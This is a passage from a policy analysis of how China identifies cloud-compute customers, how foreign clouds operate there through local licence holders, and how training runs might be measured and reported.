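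China could therefore extend its existing banking duty to compute providers for rentals above a certain size, or let providers rely on a check that the customer's bank has already done. The second option would be cheaper, but banks treat the records of these checks as confidential, so somebody would have to authorise them to share the result.

A provider that asked for owners' home addresses and dates of birth without being required to might now get into trouble, because the Cybersecurity Law forbids companies to collect personal information unrelated to the service they provide. The provider could say that it wants to know whom it is dealing with, but a customer could reply that shareholders' home addresses have nothing to do with renting accelerators. China would have to settle the matter by creating a clear legal duty to collect this information.

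Article 21 probably applies to Chinese resellers too, since they provide a cloud service to their own users. If so, each company in the chain has to identify only its direct customers. The article doesn't require a reseller to give its customers' names to the operator, or the operator to check that the reseller has identified them.

The fraud law already has stricter rules for SIM cards used in connected devices. A company that buys these cards in bulk and sells equipment containing them must verify and register each buyer's identity, then send the buyers' details to the telephone operator along with its own sales and stock figures. Telephone companies must also write the duty to identify customers into their contracts with sales agents, and are responsible for whether the agents carry it out. Legislators could copy both provisions for compute, and the result would be at least as strict as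 the reseller clause in the American proposal. Resellers would dislike giving data-centre operators their customer lists, because the operators could approach those customers directly. Sending the names to an authority or a neutral registry instead would avoid this.

Egan and Heim wanted customers to state their purpose, but neither country's rules require this. The closest equivalent is "scope of use" in China's cybercrime bill, which the bill does not define. It might mean "training a language model" or simply "internal company use". The bill applies the term to hosting and the rental of server space. It does not name cloud services, but its list ends with a Chinese word for "and so on", which may cover them. If legislators clarified these points, China could require a stated purpose before the United States does.

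### The Shenzhen company's two files

Suppose the founder of the Shenzhen company owns 30% of it in her own name. Another 40% belongs to a holding company whose registered shareholder is her brother, who votes as she tells him to. Small investors own the remaining 30%. A hired manager is the legal representative. The model is for a client in Beijing that does not want its name on the contract.

In the first case, the 2,000 accelerators are in a data centre in Guizhou, and the Shenzhen company rents them through a Chinese reseller. The operator in Guizhou asks for the reseller's business licence, looks it up and opens the account. The reseller does the same with the Shenzhen company. The reseller's file contains the company's name, address and legal representative, and perhaps a telephone number. It doesn't name the founder or her brother unless the reseller chose to look up the shareholders.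 The client in Beijing does not appear in the reseller's identity file or the operator's.

The Chinese police could get the reseller's name from the operator and the company's name from the reseller. The company's bank should know who the beneficial owners are, and the telephone company knows who holds the number. So the Chinese state can reconstruct most of the ownership if it has a reason to look, while the provider cannot. A foreign government would find what Chinese providers know about their large customers much less reassuring than what the Chinese authorities could find out.

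In the second case, the company goes through a reseller in Singapore to use accelerators that an American cloud company runs. If the 2024 proposal had become law, the reseller would have had to collect the full American list of details, including the beneficial owners. The founder counts as a beneficial owner because she holds more than 25% of the company and controls it in practice. Her brother would appear on paper as the owner of a large stake. Whether the file showed that he merely votes on her behalf would depend on how honest the company was and how persistently the reseller asked.

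The client in Beijing would be missing from the American file too, because it hired the company but is not one of its owners. Both systems identify the customer and leave the end user to be discovered later, so a common standard would also need to ask customers whether they are training the model for someone else, and if so, for whom.

If a common standard asked for the longer American list, it would need a size threshold to protect civil liberties as well as to limit costs. Nie argues that the cybercrime bill uses fraud partly as a pretext, and that its real-name rules would make technical anonymity almost impossible for dissidents. The bill would also let police detain people without trial for up to 15 days for serious breaches. A compute standard doesn't need such rules or penalties for ordinary users. With a threshold, Western governments could ask China to collect more information about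 companies that rent hundreds of accelerators, without endorsing identity checks on individuals or asking Beijing to extend them.

### False and borrowed identities

Real-name rules have not stopped people from using other people's names. The fraud law banned the illegal sale, rental and lending of phone cards, bank accounts and internet accounts at the end of 2022. Offenders face a fine of up to ten times what they earned, and up to 15 days' detention in serious cases. But in January 2026, the Ministry of Public Security wrote in its note on the cybercrime bill that criminals were using large numbers of "black" cards, accounts, lines and devices. It described an organised trade in which some people supply these and others run the fraud.

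The bill's list of banned practices suggests how the trade works. People register accounts with false identity details or someone else's business licence. They use SIM cards meant for machines, control many phone cards at once, and switch network addresses to get past limits on registration. Others collect accounts that somebody else opened. To counter this, the bill would provide for repeated identity checks, a cap on the number of accounts, and blacklists.

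This evidence is weaker than it looks. The ministry gives no figures, and it had reason to stress the problem because it was arguing for wider powers. Most of what it describes concerns telephone, bank and social media accounts, which are cheap and easy to use in bulk. But splitting the Shenzhen company's order into 250 accounts with eight accelerators each would break up the cluster it needs for a large training run, even if it could buy 250 identities. The company needs one large contract, which means negotiations, invoices and regular payments large enough that somebody will notice.

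The more likely problem is a genuine company acting for someone else. Such a company has a valid licence, a real legal representative and a telephone number that belongs to the right person. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the state broadcaster CCTV in July 2026 that online offenders often switch to a new corporate shell and carry on. He was talking about rumours, paid posters and misuse of data, but a company that wanted to hide a training run could do the same.

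Dynamic verification would do little to stop people who lend their identity or are paid to front a company, because they can answer the phone and pass the second check themselves. It works against stolen identities, because the thief may be unable to pass that check. The source of payment would be a better warning sign. If a company with ten employees and little capital rents 2,000 accelerators, and the money comes from another firm's account, the provider has a reason to ask who the real customer is. The American proposal would have put the source of payment in the customer file, whereas Chinese law leaves that information with the bank.

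## Foreign clouds in China and who holds their customer records

China's real-name rules require the company that provides a cloud service to identify its customers. For the Chinese versions of Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, that company is a Chinese firm. A business that uses Microsoft Azure in Shanghai signs a contract with 21Vianet, and one that uses Amazon Web Services in Beijing signs with Sinnet. These firms hold the customer records, so a common standard that placed its duties on Microsoft and Amazon could miss their customers in China.

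### Licences and foreign ownership

Chinese law treats cloud computing as a value-added telecommunications service, meaning one that runs on top of the basic telephone and data networks. The provider needs a licence from MIIT for internet data centre (IDC) business. Cloud services are a special type of IDC business, called internet resource collaboration services (IRCS), and need their own authorisation. Microsoft reports that 21Vianet obtained the IRCS authorisation in August 2017, when the requirement was new. The law firm Simmons & Simmons says in *China to lift foreign investment limit in value-added telecom services* that a cloud provider usually also needs a licence for content delivery, which is keeping copies of web content close to users. A company that only rents out accelerators for training may not need the content delivery licence.

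Foreign companies have had great difficulty getting these licences. Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for business customers, explains that only a locally registered company with less than 50% foreign investment can apply. American companies may in practice have been unable to hold even a minority stake. When MIIT approved the first exceptions in 2025, the Shanghai government's *China expands foreign investment in telecom sector with pilot program in Shanghai* (2025) described them as the first opening of data-centre and cloud services to overseas capital from outside Hong Kong and Macao. This would explain why Microsoft and Amazon licensed their technology to Chinese operators.

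MIIT announced the pilot behind those exceptions on 8 April 2024. It allows full foreign ownership in Beijing, Shenzhen, two areas of Shanghai (Lin-gang and Pudong) and nearly all of Hainan, according to White & Case's *Breaking barriers*. The first 13 companies received approval in February 2025. *China approves pilot operations in value-added telecom services* (Ma, 2025) lists subsidiaries of Siemens, HSBC and Airbus among them. By June 2026, 166 companies had approval, and China's State Council says they can offer their services nationwide. USITO, an association of American technology companies in China, adds in *MIIT Released an Update on the Progress of the VATs Opening-Up Pilot* that geographic, operational and regulatory conditions apply.

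The figure of 166 counts companies, not the accelerators they have. A bank or an aircraft maker probably wants the licence to offer software to its own industry, and the Shanghai government mentions digital healthcare, financial technology and human-resources services. There is little sign so far that foreign companies are using the pilot to rent out compute for AI training.

### Azure and Amazon Web Services in China

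Microsoft describes Azure in China as a physically separate cloud. Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology, a subsidiary in the 21Vianet group, operates and sells it. A customer must have a legal entity in mainland China and must create a new organisation ID, because Azure's global login does not work there.

Amazon Web Services China lists Sinnet as the operator of its Beijing region and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) as the operator of its Ningxia region. Sinnet's customer agreement (2025) names Amazon's affiliates only as "Technical Providers", which develop and maintain the technology but are not parties to the contract. Sinnet controls the data centres and servers, Chinese law governs the agreement, and disputes go to arbitration in Beijing. NWCD uses matching terms. In 2017 Amazon agreed to sell the Beijing region's hardware to Sinnet for more than $300 million, as Capacity Media's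 *AWS arrives in Ningxia to set up second cloud partnership in China* reported.

| | Azure in China | Amazon Web Services in China |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the telecommunications licences | 21Vianet | Sinnet in Beijing, NWCD in Ningxia |
| Signs the customer contract | 21Vianet, plus a sales partner if the customer buys through one | Sinnet or NWCD |
| Runs the data centre | 21Vianet | Sinnet or NWCD |
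| Verifies identity | 21Vianet | Sinnet or NWCD |
| Can see usage | 21Vianet and the customer; a sales partner sees at least what it bills | The operator and the customer; Amazon's affiliates may see some of it when they give support |
| Accounts | Separate from global Azure | Separate from global Amazon accounts, but shared by the two Chinese regions |

Amazon's arrangement was still in place in November 2026, when 智东西's *亚马逊云科技宣布在华三大能力升级，进一步完善Agentic AI全栈技术能力* (2026) reported that the regions run by Sinnet and NWCD had added 277 services and functions since the start of the year. In April 2026, Microsoft's documentation described 21Vianet as the operator of Azure in China. In August, AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026) reported that at least 15 of Microsoft's Chinese branch offices and joint ventures had closed in five years. It also reported that the company had considered leaving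 China in 2023 but had no current plans to do so. If Microsoft did leave, the old customer records would presumably stay with 21Vianet.

Sinnet keeps more customer information than the law requires. Its privacy policy (Sinnet, 2024) lists names, postal and email addresses, telephone numbers, bank or card details, network addresses, and usage and payment history. It also lists the identity number of the person responsible for network security at the customer's company. These records cover most of the fields in the 2024 American proposal, but not the beneficial owners.

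The contracts also partly solve the problem of resellers. A customer that buys Azure through a sales partner signs one agreement with the partner and another with 21Vianet. If the Shenzhen company had bought its compute this way, 21Vianet would have its name, whereas the operator in Guizhou knew only the reseller. Sinnet's standard agreement forbids customers to resell the service. Neither contract reveals a client for whom the customer is secretly training a model, but China could require customers who make large rentals through a reseller to sign with the operator too, as 21Vianet's customers do.

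Separate accounts create a different gap. If the Shenzhen company rented 1,000 accelerators from Sinnet and 1,000 from NWCD through its one Chinese account, the two operators could notice the combined total, because Sinnet's terms give the other Chinese operator access to account information, including billing details. But if the company rented the second 1,000 from Amazon in Singapore, it would need a global account, and these contracts don't require anyone to add the two together. Large Chinese companies use Western clouds abroad. AsiaOne reports that Microsoft stayed in China partly because it profited from serving companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which need Western technology for their overseas operations.

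A common standard could require both files to include the registration number of the customer's ultimate parent. An authority that received both reports could then match them, even if a Hong Kong or Singapore subsidiary had signed one of the contracts.

### Could a US court order reach the records?

The main argument for putting the duty on Microsoft and Amazon anyway is that US law can already make them produce data stored abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a cloud company subject to US jurisdiction must comply with a valid warrant or other legal demand for customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. If Amazon controls the records that Sinnet holds, this requirement can apply to them even though Sinnet's name is on the contract.

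This argument works best for support data. Sinnet's privacy policy allows it to share personal information with Amazon's affiliates for technical and customer support. Once an affiliate has that information, a US court could well decide that Amazon, its American parent, controls the information. But a support request might contain only an engineer's name and telephone number, and perhaps the size of a cluster that had failed. It would be unlikely to name the customer's owners or give the customer's total compute use. The policy also bars the affiliates from using the information for other purposes, and any transfer out of China has to comply with Chinese law.

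The argument is weaker for Sinnet's own customer files, because Sinnet is not an Amazon subsidiary. US courts usually ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the records, and some also accept a practical ability to get them. Amazon's legal right would depend on its technology contracts with Sinnet. Because Amazon maintains the software, a prosecutor could argue that its engineers can reach the records. Amazon could reply that this would mean breaking into another company's files. China also restricts giving data to foreign authorities, so Amazon's staff in China could face penalties there for obeying an American order.

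Microsoft once tried a similar separation in Germany. T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, acted as trustee for customer data, and Microsoft could not see the data without its approval. Vella writes in *National Partner Clouds* that this addressed concerns about the CLOUD Act and access by foreign governments. Microsoft closed the service in October 2021. The German case is evidence that customers wanted a local trustee, but it doesn't show whether a US court would have accepted the trustee's role as a reason to refuse an order.

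Even a successful order would be a poor substitute for a customer standard, because investigators have to know roughly whose records they want and why. A standard is meant to identify large customers before anyone suspects them. China would also probably respond to the first such order by making Sinnet share less with Amazon.

### The brand owner or the licence holder

A standard could put the duties on the *brand owner*, the company under whose name the compute is sold. Microsoft would then have to identify 21Vianet's customers as well as its own. If Microsoft failed to do so, the US government could fine it, which it cannot easily do to a company in Shanghai. But Microsoft would have to ask 21Vianet for the customer records, and 21Vianet could refuse or might need official permission to send them. The reseller clause in the 2024 American proposal would not have helped much, because 21Vianet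 runs its own service with licensed technology and does not resell capacity in Microsoft's data centres.

The brand is also an unreliable test, because Microsoft's duty would disappear if 21Vianet renamed the service, even though the machines, customers and technology stayed the same.

The alternative is to put the duties on the licence holder. 21Vianet, Sinnet and NWCD would identify their customers, keep the records and report large training runs to a Chinese authority, just as Alibaba would for its own cloud. They already have the contracts and the usage data, and they would take the threat of losing their licences seriously. Sinnet has responded to official pressure before. In 2017 it warned customers to stop using unapproved VPNs, which let people reach blocked foreign websites, and said it would shut down the services of those who did not. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon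 China partner Sinnet tells user to stop using illegal VPNs* quotes an employee saying the company was acting on government instructions.

That responsiveness would make the duty easy to enforce inside China, but it would also give Washington little reason to treat a report from Sinnet as more independent than one from Alibaba. Sinnet's report would fall under Chinese law alone, even though the service carries an American brand.

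The standard would need to use the term "licence holder" carefully. A landlord that leases space in a data centre may hold an IDC licence but see only locked racks and an electricity meter. A company that trains models on its own machines and serves nobody else needs no such licence. The standard could instead put the duty on whoever controls access to the accelerators and measures their use. That would nearly always be a licensed operator for rented compute in China, and the company itself for internal training.

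This is the better choice, and it leaves room for a smaller duty on the brand owner. Microsoft and Amazon could give their own government a list of the companies that run services under their names abroad, and write the standard's duties into their technology contracts with those companies. No customer names would have to leave China. Amazon has some power to insist on such terms, since Sinnet's customer agreement lets Sinnet end the service immediately if a technology partner withdraws. But Amazon would not see the files itself, so it would be relying on Sinnet's word or on a local auditor.

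For now, a badly drafted rule would probably miss few large training runs on these clouds. AsiaOne reports that US export controls have hindered Microsoft's efforts to expand its AI and cloud businesses in China. That could change if the operators obtained H200s under the January 2026 rule, but the customer checks attached to those sales would apply regardless of the name on the service.

The pilot could complicate the choice later. Suppose Microsoft opened a wholly owned cloud company in Lin-gang and MIIT gave it a licence. The subsidiary would have to report to the Chinese authorities, but a US court could order its American parent to produce the subsidiary's records. The case for such an order would be much stronger than it is with 21Vianet, and the standard would have to specify whether the American government could demand the records directly or had to ask Beijing for them.

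## Reporting large training runs through China's oversight of computing centres

No Chinese rule appears to require anyone to report a very large training run. But officials already collect much of the related information, because the government steers where companies build data centres and worries about idle chips. They count installed chips fairly thoroughly but know less about how heavily companies use them. At least one city has designed a system to collect the names of the companies that rent chips. None of this information appears to include the size of a training run.

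### The national computing network

Much of China's demand for compute comes from its eastern cities, but electricity and land are cheaper in the west. The East Data, West Computing programme therefore steers large data centres towards eight hub regions, including Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. The government now wants to link these and other centres into a national integrated computing network, so that a company can use chips in another province almost as easily as it draws power from the grid. Wang and Wu (2026) report in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* that the five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues the programme.

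Chinese officials measure AI compute in P (10¹⁵ operations per second). An H200 delivers about 1 P with 16-bit numbers. According to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the national total was 1.59 million P at the end of 2025. 廉 (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125,000 P. If these totals also refer to 16-bit numbers, the Shenzhen company's 2,000 accelerators would be about 1.6% of Hohhot's compute and 0.13% of the national total.

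Two branches of government are building platforms to monitor and schedule this capacity, and Shanghai has both. In June 2026 the city's data bureau and its communications regulator jointly invited suppliers to join (*关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, 2026). The data bureau's platform belongs to the integrated network, which the state planning commission and the National Data Administration lead. The other platform is part of MIIT's system of "interconnection nodes". 李 (2026) describes one national node, regional nodes that register, schedule and monitor compute, and industry nodes that offer it to customers.

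According to Shanghai's notice on industry nodes (2026), each node obtains unique codes from the national node for the compute it brings to market. A training-run report could use this code to identify the cluster the customer rented. The code identifies only the machines, so the report would also need to identify the customer and the job.

MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) aims to connect the "public" compute of China's leading providers by the end of 2026 and nearly all public compute by 2028. "Public" seems to mean open to outside customers, whether the owner is private or state-owned. It would include the accelerators that Alibaba rents out but not those it reserves for its own models.

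An operator that schedules jobs centrally has to know which chips are free, so it has a reason to watch capacity closely. A centre in Zhengzhou runs tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerators for customers in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and elsewhere. In *织就算力一张网* (2026), a manager at Sugon, which operates the centre, says that scheduling across centres raised the network's utilisation from under 50% to full load. This is the company's own account, and full utilisation does not show whether the network is training one large model or running thousands of small jobs.

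### Counting chips and buildings

In January 2025 Shanghai's industry authority, 上海市经济信息化委 (2025), passed on an MIIT order requiring companies to use the ministry's China Computing Power Platform to register every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks. A standard rack is a unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. If an H100-class accelerator and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, 250 kilowatts can power roughly 190 accelerators. A cluster at the American limit of 12 million TPP has about 760, so the Chinese register covers centres down to about a quarter of that size.

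The order made no exception for centres that serve only their owner, so it probably covers the private clusters of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, at least as buildings with a known capacity.

A national survey a few months later, ordered by the state planning commission, MIIT and the National Data Administration, covered the chips themselves. Shanghai's *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025) told telecommunications, data-centre and cloud companies to describe their facilities as of midnight on 31 March 2025, including centres under construction or planned. They had to report the number of chips, the share made in China and the proportion of racks in use. The listed items do not include customers or training runs.

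The National Data Administration also runs a yearly survey, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), valid until January 2028. Qualifying data companies report their total compute, the share of their servers built for AI, and how many large models they have, and they estimate their compute for the following year. National laboratories report the compute they own separately from the compute they rent. China's Statistics Law forbids using answers that identify a respondent for anything except statistics, so the government could not simply reuse these answers for a customer standard, and a training-run report would need its own legal basis.

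Energy inspectors have a third list. 上海市经济信息化委 (2026) ordered checks on computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts, enough for about 1,500 accelerators. The Shenzhen company's cluster would need around 2.6 megawatts, so it would have to be in a facility above that threshold. An annex to *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单* (2026) names 94 such facilities, including sites of Tencent, Alibaba, 21Vianet, Sinnet and the AI company SenseTime.

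ByteDance does not appear by name, but it may be a tenant in someone else's centre. Inspectors do not need to know which chips a tenant has. Under MIIT's *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), they calculate a centre's energy use and efficiency, which depend very little on whether the chips are used to train a model or to answer questions from the public.

### What officials mean by utilisation

Some Chinese utilisation figures measure the share of racks in use. Under the national plan for data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), a city should not normally plan new large centres if less than half the racks are in use at a large centre it has had for more than a year. This discourages local governments from building centres without enough demand. The share of racks in use doesn't show what the computers are doing, because the computers in a full rack can still be idle.

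Other usage figures measure sales. In the system the city of Xiamen has designed, a centre that rents out 50 P of its 100 P counts as 50% used, even if its customers leave the chips switched off. An official can't work out the size of a training run from rack use or sales, because the calculation requires the share of their top speed that the chips actually reach.

Low use is a concern, especially in centres that local governments and state-owned companies built, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by a research institute under MIIT. 央视新闻 (2026), CCTV's news service, reported that in January 2026 the ministry ordered automated monitoring of compute in all 31 provinces and at "key" computing companies by the end of the year. Its report does not name the companies or specify what data they must send. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are obvious candidates, but it is unclear whether the monitoring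 would include their internal clusters or only the capacity they sell.

### Xiamen's daily customer reports

Local governments began building scheduling platforms before MIIT had a national plan, as the ministry notes in *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025). *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), the technical specification for connecting to Xiamen's platform, has computing centres report the make, model and rated speed of every accelerator. They also report the name, industry and unified social credit code (the identification number on a business licence) of every company that rents compute.

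Suppose the Shenzhen company rented its 2,000 accelerators directly from a centre in Xiamen. Every day the platform would receive the company's name and identification code and a usage figure of about 2,000 P, divided between Chinese and Nvidia chips. It would also receive 24 hourly readings of how heavily the company used its processors, memory and network, for a total of 2,160 after 90 days. A provider could hardly send more without looking at the company's software or data.

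An official could still get the size of the run wrong, because the specification does not define the hourly figure for the accelerators. Monitoring software commonly reports the share of time a chip is doing any work at all. A chip can be busy 85% of the time and reach only 40% of its top speed, because it often waits for data from memory or other chips. If the official put 85% into the formula, the run would come out at 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's reporting threshold. With 40%, it would come out at about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below the threshold.

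The rated speed also lacks a number format, so officials would have to ask the customer which one it used.

Centres can also upload customers' contracts, and the specification includes a table of codes for the intended application. These codes come close to the statement of purpose that Egan and Heim wanted. A sufficiently detailed code could distinguish training from other uses if the customer answered truthfully.

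The system has gaps that matter for a common standard. It labels all the capacity it receives as "public", so an internal cluster falls outside it. If the Shenzhen company went through a reseller, the centre would probably report the reseller's name rather than the company's. Xiamen's specification is also only version 1.0, from November 2025, and it doesn't show that every centre in the city sends this data, or that centres elsewhere do.

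| Information | Who collects it in China | Private clusters of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | MIIT, the state planning commission and the National Data Administration | Probably covered |
| Utilisation | MIIT and local platforms, with different definitions | Unclear; "key" companies are due for monitoring, but MIIT's interconnection plan covers only public compute |
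| Customer identity | The provider under real-name rules; Xiamen's platform is designed to receive names daily | No outside customer to identify |
| Size of a training run | Apparently nobody, though Xiamen's data would allow an estimate | Not covered |
| Purpose of a training run | Xiamen has application codes for contracts | Not covered before the company offers a model to the public |

### From chips to a training run

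A cluster can far exceed the 12 million TPP in the American rule and still stay below the FLOP thresholds in Europe and in the revoked American order. The American limit is only a yardstick here, since it was not written for Chinese data centres. The table assumes that each accelerator peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume a less cautious 50%, which would raise every total by a quarter.

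| H100-class accelerators | Total TPP | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 12 million | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 381 days | 10.4 years |
| 2,000 | 31.7 million | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 158 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 29 days | 289 days |

The Shenzhen company's capacity is more than two and a half times the American limit, but its run reaches only about 62% of the EU threshold and 6% of the threshold in the revoked order. If it renewed the rental for another 90 days and continued training the same model, it would cross 10²⁵ FLOP on about day 145. Under a standard that counted each contract separately, neither rental would reach that threshold. The company would need about 3,200 accelerators to finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 90 days.

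The bottom row matches what Chinese experts consider a serious developer's cluster. According to the institute's report, pre-training a foundation model, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text, requires a cluster of around 10,000 high-end accelerators. Models with up to roughly ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, need only a centre of about 100 P. China could therefore start with the few centres able to host a very large run and still catch most of those runs.

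Even at those centres, total compute is a poor sign of training, because running finished models also takes a lot. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026), China's AI use exceeded 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over 1,000 times as much as two years earlier. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write. A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token needs about 80 billion operations to process it. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so running models in China may take as much compute each day as the EU's threshold for training one.

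The Shenzhen company would also be hard to pick out from national totals. Its 4.32 million accelerator-hours are 0.3% of the 1.407 billion hours of public AI compute that 李 gives for China as of December 2025. An authority would have to examine individual customers and ask the larger ones what they were doing.

### Splitting a run among providers

Suppose a larger developer wants 10,000 accelerators for 90 days and rents 2,500 from each of four providers. The run uses 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but each provider supplies only about 7.8 × 10²⁴, so none has to report it under a 10²⁵ threshold.

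The Chinese market is making it easier to combine compute from several providers. Fang Lei of the compute provider Jiuzhang told the newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) that a company building a foundation model could buy some compute from his firm and some from others, and use both over a fast private network. He thinks customers should develop their own systems to divide work among clouds, because they care most about the cost. Each provider might then see only its own part of the plan. Fang does not say how well a single training run would work across two sites. A developer might prefer to keep the main run in one cluster and send smaller jobs elsewhere.

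China is unusually well placed to add up each customer's compute use across platforms, since every registered company has a credit code and Xiamen's platform already asks for it. If other platforms did the same, a national authority could calculate these totals. It would also need the codes of parent companies and of resellers' customers, and separate reports on compute used abroad or in the developer's own data centre.

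For this to work, the authority would need reports of rentals well below the threshold for a training run. If providers reported every customer that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, or about 320 accelerators running throughout, the larger developer would need at least 32 providers to stay out of the reports. Adding up usage also produces false alarms, since a university might use more than 10²⁵ FLOP across fifty unrelated experiments without training a single large model. Officials should therefore ask a customer with a high total for an explanation before treating the usage as one run.

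### What model filing reveals afterwards

The CAC learns about many Chinese models through a separate filing process, but usually only after training. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative-AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm. If an application only connects to a model someone else has filed, the company registers it with the CAC's local office. By 30 April 2026, companies had completed 868 filings and 530 registrations, according to CAC figures in the trade digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026).

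Those 868 services do not correspond to 868 large training runs, because a company may offer several services based on one model or adapt a model that someone else trained, which takes far less compute. The filing rules also exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. If the Shenzhen company's client used its model only internally, or sold it only abroad, the CAC might never receive a filing.

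The rules on algorithm filing require the provider's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, and a self-assessment. They do not list the compute used in training. During an inspection, however, regulators can ask about the source and size of the training data. If they also learned the number of parameters, they could check the training run with a common rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

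Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Shenzhen company's cluster can perform almost exactly that many operations in 90 days. If the company claimed to have trained a model a tenth of that size, officials could ask what the accelerators were doing for the rest of the time. The answer may be innocent, since the formula leaves out failed attempts, experiments and later stages of training. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation should use only the active ones.

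A training-run report could borrow two questions from Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), the university's internal register of AI projects: whether a team is pre-training a model or adapting an existing one and, if adapting, what the original model's name, origin and filing number are. These answers would let officials trace several services back to one large training run. A common standard would need them at the start of training, though, when the company may not yet have decided whether to release the model.

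### Getting companies to report

China could attach a reporting duty to permissions and money that companies already want from the government. When officials approve a large data centre, they could require it to connect to the monitoring platform and report large jobs. Under the 2024 plan, they already have to consider a new centre's demand for electricity and water. But approval comes before the centre has any customers, and a condition on approval wouldn't cover centres that are already running.

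Cities could use subsidies to get existing centres to report large training runs. Suppliers that join Shanghai's platforms must report the type and amount of their compute, and in return the city promotes them and may give them funding. Some cities also offer vouchers that companies use to pay part of the cost of renting compute. A city could refuse to redeem a voucher until the provider had reported the customer and the job.

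Vouchers would reach few of the developers that matter most. Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for them, according to 廉. At $2 an accelerator-hour, the Shenzhen company's rental alone would cost about 59 million yuan. Tencent, which says it is short of compute, invested 31.94 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, 中国证券报 reports. A company spending that much has little reason to change its reporting to get a voucher.

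MIIT could require commercial clouds to report training runs as a condition of their telecommunications licence. Internal training needs no such licence, so it would require a separate reporting duty. The ministry could at least use the register of computing centres to work out where to look, provided that landlords also had to name the tenants who control the chips.

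## Military and state customers

A rule requiring data center landlords to name the tenants who control the chips in their buildings would cover some army laboratories and intelligence services. No government is likely to report such customers to a rival, so a common standard will have to include some exemption. A blanket exemption for anything military would be the easiest to negotiate. How much it would weaken the standard depends on how much large-scale AI training China's armed forces do themselves and how easily a civilian developer could use the exemption.

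### How far military-civil fusion goes

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology, suppliers and research. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces its roots to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military-linked state firms to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007. Xi Jinping has made it a pillar of his defence policy, aiming to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, draw on the whole civilian economy.

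The State Council's 2017 plan for AI development applies the policy to research. It calls for regular contact between universities, companies and the defence industry, and for shared use of research facilities. A computing cluster that serves both a university and an army laboratory would fit this plan well.

Scholars disagree about how much of this happens. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in 2021 that American officials often described the policy as if it were already working, although much of it was still an aspiration and many private companies took no part. McFaul and colleagues offer newer evidence that private companies take part. They used keyword searches and language models to identify 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found 1,560 different winners. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 reported no state ownership.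 These private vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state firms or research institutions, but state firms earned more than twice as much ($242.9 million against $100.8 million).

The study leaves out classified contracts, and many of the "private" vendors almost certainly have informal ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the fusion policy caused the pattern. An army that wants good software may simply buy it from whoever makes it, as other armies do.

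For a compute standard, the number of winners matters more than the cause. If the exemption covered every organisation that does military work, at least 1,560 Chinese customers could have claimed it, based on two years of public notices. An exemption for state-owned customers would be wider still, because it would include state banks, most universities and the big telecommunications companies, which rent out compute themselves. The exemption should therefore depend on who the computing is for, and cover only the armed forces and the intelligence and security services.

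### What the armed forces rent

Most of the contracts in that study are for drones, software, simulators and similar items, so they provide little evidence about rented compute. The clearest example of a rental is in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the corporate data company WireScreen. The paper summarises an analysis of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name a specific accelerator. In one of them, the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for accelerator time to Paratera, a commercial company that pools compute from different sources. The chips stay in an ordinary Chinese data centre and the military sends its jobs over the network.

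The contract is worth about $2.8 million. At the $2 an hour assumed for the Shenzhen company, that buys 1.4 million accelerator-hours. Even if the army used them all for one training run, with H100-class chips at 40% utilisation, the run would use only about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU's reporting threshold.

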